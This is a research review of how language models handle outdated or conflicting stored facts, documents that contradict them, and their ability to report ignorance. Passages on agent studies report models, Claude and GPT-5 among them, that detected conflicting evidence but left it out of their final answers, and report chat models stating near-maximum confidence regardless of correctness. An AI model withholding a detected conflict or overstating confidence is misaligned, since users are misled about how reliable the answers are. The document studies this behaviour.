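The "outdated" answers here name people who had already left their posts by the model's cutoff, like Thomas Tuchel at Paris Saint-Germain. The probe did not cover people who left office after the cutoff, like Governor Wolf, who belong to a separate category. Some models also gave few outdated answers. Qwen gave only 18, so a held-out fifth would contain about four, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.76 to 0.98.

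A bigger problem is that the probe may be measuring how familiar the post is to the model. A model can name a real former coach only if it has read about the club, and it is more likely to invent a coach for a club it has barely encountered. In Cheang and colleagues' tests of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, obscurity alone was nearly enough to identify such guesses. The first token of the answer may also help the probe, since a famous coach's name is itself familiar.

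Comparing outdated and invented answers about equally well-known clubs could rule out familiarity as the explanation. A better test would use clubs for which a model sometimes names a former coach and sometimes invents one, depending on the wording. A probe that could tell these answers apart would be detecting whether the model recalled or invented the name. Without such a test, the known-name signals that Ferrando and colleagues found explain the result at least as well as a separate signal for outdated recall would.

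### Why the signal seems not to reach the answer

The models gave outdated and invented names even where the probe could detect drift. Elbadry and colleagues propose that a model weighs competing office-holders as it retrieves an answer and stores the result in its hidden states, but doesn't use that result when answering. They offer three experiments in support.

The first experiment used activation patching on pairs of questions that differed only in the year, to trace how the year affects the answer. In all six models, copying the internal state at the last token in late layers restored 84–100% of the answer's advantage. Copying the state at the entity's name worked about as well in Llama-2 and Mistral but had almost no effect in the other four. The researchers suggest that the chat prompt format explains this difference, because those four models have several extra tokens after the question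 where the information can collect. The experiment shows how a year selects among names the model has stored, but it doesn't cover changes after the training cutoff.

The second experiment measured how much each feed-forward layer contributed to the score of the model's answer. The pattern across layers was very similar for outdated and invented answers, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.997, which may explain why output scores don't distinguish the two. However, a model might produce any name in roughly the same way. A comparison with correct answers would show whether the similarity is specific to wrong answers.

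The third experiment bears most directly on whether the signal matters. The researchers averaged the hidden states for outdated answers about heads of government, subtracted the average for right answers, and removed the resulting direction from four models. This changed none of Llama-2's 300 answers and 4–9% of the other models' answers. Adding the direction had a large effect. It lowered the outdated name's score in all five models tested and raised the current name's score in most of them. But it also weakened the model's preferred answer when that answer was right or invented, so its effect is not specific to outdated facts.

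The researchers removed a different direction from the one the drift probe uses. The two had an average cosine of only 0.063 and shared under 2% of their variance, so removing the first gives almost no evidence about whether the model uses the second. Testing that would require removing the directions that predict drift and checking whether the model hedges less or declines fewer questions, as well as whether it names someone else.

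Still, there are reasons to expect a drift signal to have little influence. Training rewards a model for predicting text written before its cutoff, where the latest coach named in the training data is usually the right answer. It doesn't reward allowing for later changes. A signal that A may have left also wouldn't help the model name B. It could only make the model express doubt, which is unlikely unless later training encourages it.

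Models may also fail to account for how much time has passed. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) estimated what year models treat as the present by having them continue phrases such as "In 2019 there". A model that continues with "was" treats the year as past, while "is" or "will" indicates present or future. In 13 base models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, the year at which the tense switched was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff.

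Telling a model the date hardly changes what it treats as the present. When van Adrichem and colleagues gave a year in the prompt, the models stated that year as the current one in 94.6% of tests, but they switched tense at that year in only 1.7%. A model could therefore report that it is 2026 and still treat its last training year as the present when it recalls who coaches a team, in which case the coach it recalls would have had no time to leave. This link is a conjecture because the study did not test factual answers, but it fits the finding that the drift probe works almost as well without the year in the question.

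### Why this detector worked and the conflict detector did not

Hossain and colleagues also trained linear probes on hidden states, but their probes did little better than chance at detecting stored conflicts. The two studies had three models in common, though Hossain and colleagues used the base versions and Elbadry and colleagues used the chat versions.

| | Drift probe | Conflict probe |
|---|---|---|
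| What it looks for | The post changed hands after the cutoff | The model prefers the older name without a date and the newer name with one |
| What it compares this with | Posts that had not changed hands since the cutoff | Other posts that changed hands |
| Where it reads the hidden state | First token of the answer | Last token of the question |
| AUROC, Mistral-7B | 0.925 | 0.657 |
| AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.923 | 0.598 |
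| AUROC, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.827 | 0.571 |

A shortage of examples doesn't explain the gap. Elbadry and colleagues had 263 to 499 wrong answers to drifted questions for each of these models, and Hossain and colleagues had 318 to 642 conflicts. The reading position may matter somewhat, since the drift probe has access to the start of the model's answer.

The labels differ much more. Drift is an event in the world, and signs of frequent turnover in a post help to predict it. Every post in the conflict dataset did change hands, so such signs are almost useless there. The conflict probe had to detect how one model ranks two particular names, which depends much less on the post. Of the 1,287 records that counted as a conflict in at least one of the four models Hossain and colleagues tested, only 6 did so in all four.

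The two detectors are also meant to find different kinds of outdated answers. If B replaced A before the cutoff and still coaches the team, the fact has not drifted. A model that stored both names and answers A is wrong because of a stored conflict, and the drift probe should give that question a low score. In all six models, when the model named a former holder, the probe's average score was negative if the fact had not drifted and positive if it had. This control shows that the probe doesn't simply respond to former holders' names. It also means that a system relying on the probe would miss the kind of outdated answers Hossain and colleagues studied.

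A single dataset could test both detectors on equal terms. It would include only posts that changed hands within a year of a model's cutoff, half before it and half after, so neither probe would gain much from detecting that a fact is the kind that changes. For the changes before the cutoff, researchers could check whether the model had stored the names of both officeholders. If a drift probe could still distinguish the earlier changes from the later ones, it would probably be detecting whether the model had read about a successor.

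## Does a stored conflict change how a model treats a document that contradicts it?

The usual way to give a model information from after its knowledge cutoff is to find a relevant document and add it to the prompt. If the model has learned that A coaches the team but the prompt contains a news report naming C as coach, there is a context conflict. The model might answer A, answer C or mention both. Documents in the same prompt can also contradict each other, which *Memory vs. Context* (2026) calls "inter-context" conflict.

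How much the report changes the answer may depend on what the model had stored. Suppose three models initially give C a probability of 1%, and reading the report makes C 60 times as probable relative to every other name.

| What the model had stored | Before the report | After the report | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | C 1%, other names at most 2% each | C 38%, other names about 1% each | C |
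| A only | A 95%, C 1% | A 60%, C 38% | A |
| A and B | A 45%, B 45%, C 1% | A 28%, B 28%, C 38% | C |

C ends up equally probable in all three models, but A is still the most probable answer in the model that had stored only A. By this reasoning, a document should change the top answer more easily if the model has a stored conflict than if it has one well-learned answer. But the calculation assumes that the document has the same influence whatever the model has stored. A model might give less weight to any one report on a subject if its training text contained many contradictory ones.

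### Facts that change and facts that don't

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, found that documents were less persuasive about facts that probably have conflicting versions in the training text. They tested chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on 5,689 questions of three kinds:

- **Static.** Nobody had edited the fact's entry in Wikidata.
- **Changing.** Editors had changed the entry more than once, as they would for a country's president.
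- **Disputed.** Wikipedia editors had reversed one another's changes to the fact in an article on a controversial subject.

The models answered each question without a document, then with each of two versions of a Wikipedia passage that gave different answers. To measure stored conflict, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and sorted them into *V* groups by meaning. They estimated semantic entropy as −(1/*V*) Σ log *p*(*g*ᵥ), where *p*(*g*ᵥ) is the total probability of the sampled answers in group *v*.

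Their "coherent persuasion score" measures how far a document shifts a model's output. It sorts the answers given without the document into *R* groups and those given with it into *U* groups, then compares every possible pair:

CP = (1/(*R* × *U*)) Σᵣ Σᵤ KL(*p*ᵣ, *p*ᵤ)

Here *p*ᵣ and *p*ᵤ are the average token probabilities for the answers in each group. KL(*p*, *q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ), which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

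The table shows how often a document switched a model's answer to the one in the document.

| Model | Static | Changing | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 78% | 61% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 52% | 63% |
| Qwen2-7B | 61% | 45% | 60% |

The persuasion score was also highest for static facts in every model. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that stored conflict makes facts harder to update from documents. That would be unfortunate, since facts that change need updating most.

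However, they did not show that the models had stored conflicts about these facts. Semantic entropy was slightly lower for changing facts than for static ones in Llama-2, and only slightly higher in the other two models. For changing facts in Llama-2, it had almost no correlation with the persuasion score (0.003), compared with −0.27 for the number of edits. Semantic entropy may also be a poor measure here. Ten answers can have an entropy of at most log 10, or about 2.3, but the average scores ranged from 10 to 19. The formula uses the probability of each answer's exact wording, so long answers can score high even if they all give the same name.

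A low persuasion score can also mean that the model started closer to the document's answer. In a simplified case with only two names, A and B, suppose a document leaves two models 90% sure of B. A model that started 90% sure of A would score 1.76, while one that started evenly split would score 0.51.

### The replication

*Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main results and corrected an error in the evaluation code. It also found that, without a document, the three models answered only 12–23% of the static and changing questions correctly, so many of the tests probably involved absent or weak knowledge rather than a stored conflict.

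Dey and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why Fierro and colleagues had found the opposite, that changeable facts were easier to update, with MuLan, their dataset of changeable and fixed facts. The MuLan test starts a prompt with "Imagine that" and a false version of a fact, then checks whether the model completes a sentence with the false answer. Dey and colleagues applied each study's test to both datasets. They tested the chat version of Llama-2-7B in all four combinations.

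| Dataset | Test | Static facts updated | Changing facts updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicQA | Passage | 73% | 58% |
| DynamicQA | "Imagine that" | 44% | 27% |
| MuLan | Passage | 70% | 80% |
| MuLan | "Imagine that" | 39% | 52% |

The direction of the difference depended on the dataset, not the test, probably because the datasets define a changing fact differently. In DynamicQA, 1,369 of the 2,495 changing facts had an edit count of just 2, and an edit may do no more than correct an error or add a synonym. Some of the questions about changing facts ask who directed a film, which doesn't change. MuLan uses kinds of fact that do change, so it is better evidence about them, but its result did not hold across model sizes. Changeable facts were easier to update in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 (47% against 38%), but there was almost no difference in the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter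 versions.

Both original findings therefore held up on their own data, but neither supports a general rule about changing facts. MuLan's update test also provides little evidence about stored conflict, because it uses only facts that a model already gets right with high confidence, which usually excludes those where the model is split between two answers. The experiment by Xiao and colleagues tests stored conflict more directly, since they checked whether a model's answers were consistent or divided before giving it a document.

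### Signs of a context conflict inside the model

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, first asked Llama-3-8B questions without a document to find out what it had stored. They then gave it passages that either supported or contradicted its answers, and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to tell the two cases apart. The probe was no better than chance in the early layers, but its accuracy rose to about 90% at layer 14 of 32. Llama-2-7B showed the same trend.

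A separate probe, which predicted whether Llama-3 would give its stored answer or the document's, improved until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model selects a source after detecting the conflict. The evidence for that order is weak because the two probes peak only two layers apart and neither shows that later layers use the information.

The conflict probe may also detect signs that a passage has been altered. Researchers often create contradictory passages by replacing a name in a genuine one, which can leave text that doesn't quite make sense. The probe might respond to such passages even if the model had stored nothing about the subject. A useful control would be to test the probe on altered passages about facts the model never learned.

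In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a model that favour stored knowledge or the prompt. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome, then asked for the capital. In the later layers, they found attention heads that recalled Paris ("memory heads") and others that copied Rome ("context heads"). Across eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, they could raise the use of stored answers from 50% to 94%, or the use of the prompt's answers from 50% to 89%, depending on which heads they removed.

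When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 98% of the time. It seemed to copy its answer from the prompt instead of recalling it, so stored knowledge may help determine which of two documents a model follows. However, the true statement came first in the prompt, which may have contributed to this result.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's role can change with how a false claim is presented. They identified four heads in Gemma-2B whose removal made the model more likely to repeat a false capital stated in one sentence. When a coherent paragraph supported the false capital, removing two of the same heads made the model less likely to repeat it. For one head, the effect changed from an increase of 13 percentage points to a decrease of 17.

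The paragraphs were also far more persuasive than single sentences. The table shows average accuracy on six kinds of fact.

| Model | No false claim | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 78% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 83% | 26% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 11% | 0.4% |

The models still had the right answers stored. Li and colleagues recorded the output of a few attention heads in one run, then added scaled copies of it in a second run. This restored accuracy on questions that followed a false paragraph to 73% in Gemma and 83% in Llama-2.

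They also prove that a small two-layer network can use the same head to recall facts and to copy from the prompt. Given a context conflict, it produces the stored answer if

e^(*C*₁) × *C*₃ < e^(*C*₂) × *C*₄

*C*₁ and *C*₂ measure how strongly the head attends to the answer in the prompt and to the subject of the question, respectively. *C*₃ and *C*₄ measure how strongly it then promotes the copied answer and the recalled answer. The network outputs the stronger answer, and no part of it represents the disagreement between the two, so a model can resolve a conflict without detecting it.

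### Noticing a conflict and mentioning it

A model can also detect a conflict without telling the user. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents, systems that let a model search the web and run programs over many steps. The agents used Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers asked each question in free form and as multiple choice to find the answer a model had already learned. They kept the question only if the two answers agreed, then gave the model two passages that contradicted each other. In the control version, the passages agreed with each other and with the truth.

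Harder research tasks had a different check. The model answered without tools, then was asked whether it confirmed its answer. If it confirmed a wrong answer, the task counted as a conflict, because the model might find evidence against that answer while working.

The study scores correctness separately from three behaviours: identifying a specific conflict or missing fact while working, taking a further step to resolve it, and telling the user about a specific disagreement or alternative in the final answer. The last score covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often agents mentioned a conflict when they were right.

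Contradictory passages lowered accuracy from 39–65% to 3–7% in the four models tested. Claude was excluded because none of its questions passed the belief check. Among wrong answers, 68% of Nemotron's mentioned the disagreement, compared with 35% and 49% for the two Qwen models and 3% for GPT-5.

The gap between detecting a problem and reporting it was clearest for Claude on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. Its F1 score for identifying conflicts and missing facts was 90 out of 100, but none of its roughly 50 wrong final answers on the conflict tasks mentioned a conflict. Prompting sometimes made a large difference. On MoNaCo, whose questions require information from many documents, GPT-5 originally acknowledged unresolved conflicts in 2% of its wrong answers. When instructed to acknowledge them, it did so in 61%, while its accuracy fell from 30% to 23%.

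Low identification scores on the research tasks are harder to interpret, because an agent may never have found evidence against its original belief. The scores also depend on GPT-5's judgments, which matched the majority of three human annotators on 70–72% of a deliberately difficult sample.

The belief check also removes the cases most relevant to stored conflict. On about a fifth of the questions, GPT-5 and both Qwen models gave a free-form answer that either differed from their multiple-choice answer or was not among the options. Some of these models may have stored two answers, but the study did not test how they responded to documents on those questions.

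### How the wording of a claim changes the response

The same false claim can be more or less persuasive depending on its wording. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 versions of each of 3,462 false claims, such as "London is the capital of France". They analysed 16 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

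After reading a claim that London is the capital of France, a model had to say whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. Answering "no" and then "yes" counted as following the claim, while "yes" and then "no" counted as keeping the stored answer. The researchers divided the number of times a model followed the claim by the number of times it did either.

Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and sentences addressed to a child were more persuasive than average. Tentative claims, questions and reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes...") were less persuasive than average. Some of these differences reflect what the sentences mean rather than how persuasive they are. A model that answers "London" after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may only be answering within the supposition. And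 "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" doesn't claim that London is the capital, so it gives no reason to answer "London".

Larger Llama and Gemma models generally followed false claims less than smaller ones did. Chat versions usually followed them less than base models, though Qwen3-8B's chat version followed them more than its base model. Comparing update rates between studies that word their documents differently is therefore risky. But wording alone does not explain why DynamicQA and MuLan disagree, because changeable facts were still easier to update when Dey and colleagues gave the MuLan questions Wikipedia-style passages.

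Here too, the method excludes likely stored conflicts. Du and colleagues used a fact only if the model accepted the true answer and rejected the false one before reading the claim. A model that had stored both answers might say "yes" to both questions, which would exclude that fact.

### Does detecting one kind of conflict imply detecting the other?

In a context conflict, the prompt contains one of the conflicting answers, so the model can compare it with what it recalls about the subject. When a model has stored both answers, the prompt may contain neither, and the model may never compare them. A probe that detects a clash between a document and a stored answer therefore doesn't show that the model can detect a clash between two stored answers.

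The layers where researchers found each signal are only weak evidence of a difference. Zhao and colleagues' probe worked best before the middle of Llama-3-8B. Pham and colleagues saw signs of stored conflicts only near the final layers, but they measured entropy instead of training a probe, so the difference in layers could be due to the method.

Researchers could test this directly with models trained on invented biographies, where the training text gives some people one university and others two. They could show the models a report that names a new university for each person, then check whether the models accept it more or less often for people with two universities than for people with one. They could then remove the report and ask the question alone, using a probe trained to detect conflict between a document and a model's stored knowledge. If the probe gave higher scores for people with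 two universities than for people the models had barely learned about, even when the answers were equally uncertain, then conflict within stored knowledge and conflict with a document would probably share an internal signal.

A stored conflict might also become a context conflict once the model starts to answer. After the model writes "A", that name is part of its context and could clash with a stored B. None of these studies tested this, but if it happens, a stored conflict would be easier to detect after an answer than before one.

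## Can models say which state they are in?

When someone writes "I don't know" on a web page, they are describing their own ignorance, not the model's. Suppose the training text includes an interview in which a reporter asks who coaches a team and a fan answers "B". A model that has seen no other text about the team predicts this answer best by spreading its probability over plausible names, and any probability it gives to "I don't know" makes the prediction worse. Its hidden states may carry a signal that the team is unfamiliar, but predicting text does not train it to connect that signal with those words.

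Later training as an assistant can make the connection, as it evidently did for unfamiliar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the connection may form late. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models' faithful reports about their decisions lagged far behind their performance on those decisions, then emerged sharply.

Models often state more confidence than their internal signals support. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Probes on the hidden states for the same questions have AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8, so the hidden states contain some information about whether the answer is right, though not a great deal. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence on a hard multiple-choice exam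 was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token probabilities. The worst failures came when the model's probability was spread widely across the options.

### Recognising a question that has no answer

An informal analysis of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B found a similar gap on SelfAware, a set of 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 unanswerable ones, such as what people born deaf hear when they think. By layer 15, a linear probe could distinguish the two kinds with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. But the model declined 24% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so whether it declined was almost unrelated to the property that the probe detected.

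Some of this behaviour may be reasonable. Many of the answerable questions are trivia that an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't know, and a thoughtful reply to a philosophical question may count as an answer even if it offers no firm conclusion.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested the same Llama model and four others with 2 to 14 billion parameters on the same dataset, SelfAware. Probes for answerability had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for classifiers trained on the models' confidence in their answers. But a classifier given only the words each question contained reached 0.87. SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ from the others in subject and vocabulary, so a probe can score well by detecting the kind of question.

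Wagner's second test used real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. Classifying the questions by their words alone now gave an AUROC of 0.59, while the trained probes reached 0.69 to 0.73. Asking the models whether they could answer, or whether the question's premise was sound, gave at most 0.67. The hidden states still held more information than the models' answers, but the gap was far smaller than the SelfAware results suggest. Telling the models to point out false assumptions didn't close it. With that instruction, Llama objected to 74% of the questions that had a false assumption and 57% of those that didn't.

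One possible reason is that different causes contribute to the same tendency to decline. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built steering directions for Qwen3-4B from pairs of questions that shared a template. One set paired an ambiguous question with a clear one ("the film *Casino Royale*" or "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*"), another paired an invented novel with a real one, and a third paired a harmful request with a harmless one. Adding or subtracting any one of these directions in the middle layers changed how often the model declined all three kinds of question. If the three causes share a component, a model could easily decline without representing the cause. The experiment measured only whether Qwen declined, not the reasons it gave.

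Models may differ in how clearly they separate correctness from refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B has separate signals for whether an attempted answer is right and whether the model will decline to answer, but does not find the same clear separation in Qwen3.

### Three allowed replies

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can give the right reason for declining. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has over 3,500 questions from six datasets. The model reasons step by step, then must do one of three things:

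- answer the question;
- reply that the question is ambiguous or lacks information, which the researchers call data uncertainty;
- reply that the question has a single answer but that the model can't reliably produce it, which they call model uncertainty.

The flawed questions come from SelfAware and from mathematics problems with a condition removed. The answerable questions are hard. Some require several facts that a person would normally look up, and others are olympiad mathematics problems. An answerable question counts as beyond a model's ability only once that model has failed to answer it correctly, in which case the right reply was to admit its own limit.

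Each reason for declining has its own F1 score, which combines how often the model gives that reason when it should with how rarely it gives it when it shouldn't. Suppose a model calls a share *a* of the flawed questions flawed, and wrongly says the same about a share *b* of the answerable questions it failed. Ren and colleagues' formula then simplifies to

F1 = 2*a* / (1 + *a* + *b*)

The own-limit score uses the same formula, but *a* is the share of failures on which the model admits its limit, and *b* is the share of flawed questions on which it wrongly does so. A model that labeled 80% of flawed questions as flawed, and wrongly labeled 30% of its failures the same way, would score 1.6/2.1, or 76%, for detecting flawed questions.

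The table shows 7 of the 18 models, with all figures in per cent.

| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | Knowledge: flawed questions | Knowledge: own limit | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: flawed questions | Reasoning: own limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 38.1 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 | 89.8 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
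| GPT-5 mini | 2.4 | 69.8 | 48.9 | 76.6 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extended reasoning | 5.4 | 69.8 | 4.0 | 53.9 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 18.0 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 14.4 | 67.9 | 40.5 | 80.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models recognise flawed questions reasonably well but are much worse at admitting their own limits. Their results support the second claim more clearly than the first. A model that called every question flawed would have *a* = *b* = 1 and score 67% for flawed questions, so Qwen3-8B's 69.8% on knowledge tasks is weak evidence that it can recognise them. Gemini 3 Flash's two knowledge scores imply that it admitted its own limit on only about 17–24% of the answerable questions it failed.

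The two versions of Qwen3-235B differed most. They were about equally accurate on the reasoning tasks, but the instruct version had an own-limit score of 84.8 and the reasoning version scored 0.0. The reasoning version still scored 68.1 for flawed questions, so it could evidently use the reply format. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for long reasoning teaches models to expect a solution, so they call the question flawed when they can't find one. On reasoning tasks, the reasoning version had the lower own-limit score at all five Qwen3 sizes. But on knowledge tasks it had the higher score at three of the five, and GPT-5 mini, another reasoning model, had the highest own-limit score of any model on reasoning tasks. The effect of reasoning training therefore seems to depend on the task and on how the developer trained the model.

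Models confused questions they could not answer with questions that had no definite answer, and they made the mistake in both directions. When asked which joke an editor had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008, they often called the question vague, although it has a definite answer. When a mathematics problem left out a necessary quantity, they often introduced symbols for the unknowns and then gave their own inability to work them out as the reason they could not answer.

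Asking for a reason seems to have had little effect on how often the models declined. Ren and colleagues compared the three-reply prompt with one that allowed only a plain "I don't know", using Qwen3-4B and GPT-5 mini on one of the knowledge datasets. Each model declined about as often under both prompts. This fits the idea that the models have a general tendency to decline and supply the reason separately.

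### Training a model to give the right reason

Ren and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many problems and makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. They used 5,000 mathematics problems. Of these, 2,852 were ordinary, 1,594 were versions rewritten by a language model to be extremely hard, and 554 were versions with information removed. The rewards were:

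- +1 for a right answer or for the right reason for declining;
- 0 for admitting its own limit on an ordinary problem;
- −1 for anything else.

On an ordinary problem, if a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so it does better to admit its limit when *p* is below one half.

| Model | Training | Own limit, knowledge | Own limit, reasoning | Flawed questions, reasoning |
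|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 7.6 | 23.3 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary problems only | 1.7 | 13.3 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | All three kinds | 20.7 | 53.5 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | None | 35.6 | 18.7 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | All three kinds | 54.1 | 60.8 | 66.2 |

Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The second row matters for developers because reinforcement learning on answerable problems alone is common, and here it made the model worse at giving either reason.

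The gains on knowledge questions are encouraging because the training used only mathematics, but it isn't clear what the models learned. A problem received the "own limit" label because someone had rewritten it to be very hard, not because the model being trained had failed it. A model could therefore earn the reward by learning what hard problems look like, without using any internal signal of whether it could solve them.

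### How current models do

The models tested in UA-Bench are well behind those of late 2026. More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis. Its main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower the score. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Claude Fable 5.1 later scored 43 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67.

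Most of that last improvement came from greater knowledge. Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right, so an index of 43 implies that it got about 24% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Fable 5.2 got 79% right and about 12% wrong, again leaving about 9%. It declined a larger share of the questions it couldn't answer than Fable 5.1 did, but it still gave wrong answers to over half of them. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

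A low rate of wrong answers doesn't by itself show self-knowledge. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about 1 billion parameters, was the most reliable at declining instead of giving a wrong answer. It gave wrong answers to just 1% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. A model with very little knowledge can achieve this by declining nearly every question. The test also accepts any way of declining, so it can't show whether a model has no answer or has two competing ones.

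### Self-knowledge or a good sense of difficulty?

A model can also report its limits accurately without using information about its own state. Anyone can guess that a language model is more likely to know who France's president is than who coaches a third-division club. If a model's reports rest on such guesses, another model should be able to judge the first model's limits equally well.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from an exam question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate. They conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama gets 78.3% of these questions right, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate. The two models' accuracy scores therefore don't show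 that either had learned which questions Llama would fail, or how it would fail them.

In a more sensitive test, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) trained probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B would answer a question correctly. Each probe used either the model's own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. Over all questions, probes using another model's hidden states often worked about as well. However, the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that detected Gemma's success would usually predict Llama's too.

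The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now predicted its success better than the other model's did in every comparison, by about 5%. On mathematics they gave no advantage. The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret, because on these questions signs that one model will succeed are signs that the other will fail. But a general sense of difficulty can't explain the advantage, so hidden states seem to hold some information about whether that particular model can recall a fact.

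Whether models can put such private information into words is less certain. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were more helpful for predicting their behaviour on other questions. This may be because models have access to their internal states, or only because the same weights produce both the explanation and the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's responses to altered prompts. Neither model learned to predict its own responses better than the other did.

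*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A model's report must depend on something that the input alone does not reveal, and the model must represent its own state as such, not just react to it. Some models can detect when researchers have added a vector to their hidden states, which seems to meet the first condition. But the four open models that Singh and colleagues tested often gave the same report when an unusual prompt, rather than an added vector, had pushed them towards a concept, so they may have been detecting only that something was odd.

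For most purposes, a good sense of a question's difficulty may be enough to detect ignorance. It would be much less useful for detecting stored conflict, which depends on the particular model's training data. Hardly any of the conflicts that Hossain and colleagues found were common to all four of their models, so the question alone would give a model little evidence of whether it had stored a conflict.

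### Reporting a conflict or an old answer

UA-Bench has no reply for a model that has learned two incompatible answers. If a model has stored both A and B as a team's coach, the correct reply under the benchmark is to admit its own limit, as if it had never heard of the team. The model might reasonably reply that the question is underspecified, since adding a year could settle it, but UA-Bench would score that as a mistake. A confident but outdated answer would also be wrong.

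There seems to be no published test of whether models can report a conflict in their stored knowledge. The nearest test concerns context conflict, where the prompt contradicts a stored fact. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B and Gemma-3-27B such prompts, measured from the hidden states how strongly each answer was represented, and sorted the results into three levels. After 30 labelled examples, the models assigned new cases to the right level 42–54% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained probes on only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. These probes were right 48–57% of the time. They had more examples than the models did, but their success shows that the names alone reveal much of the answer. Using invented people like those of Pham and colleagues would avoid this problem, because a made-up name doesn't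 reveal whether the training text contradicted itself about that person.

There also seem to be no tests of whether models can report that an answer is probably outdated. Elbadry and colleagues used a probe to detect likely drift and did not ask the models about it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues got a small model to report when it had learned something, but only after training it to do so, and none of the facts had changed.

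*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models can say which state they are in. It uses 2,226 facts about US share prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. The models chose among three or four values and, in a separate question, said whether they knew the value or were guessing. The accuracy figures leave out most facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.

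GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the remaining facts but claimed to know only about 45% of them (38% of the full set). When it claimed not to know a fact from before its knowledge cutoff, it still chose the right value 75% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. Qian and colleagues treat this as knowledge that the model fails to report. Some of these reports may be accurate, though, because a model that remembers a share price only roughly can often pick the right option without knowing the exact figure. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, erred in the other direction, claiming to know about 70% of the facts but getting only 36–37% right.

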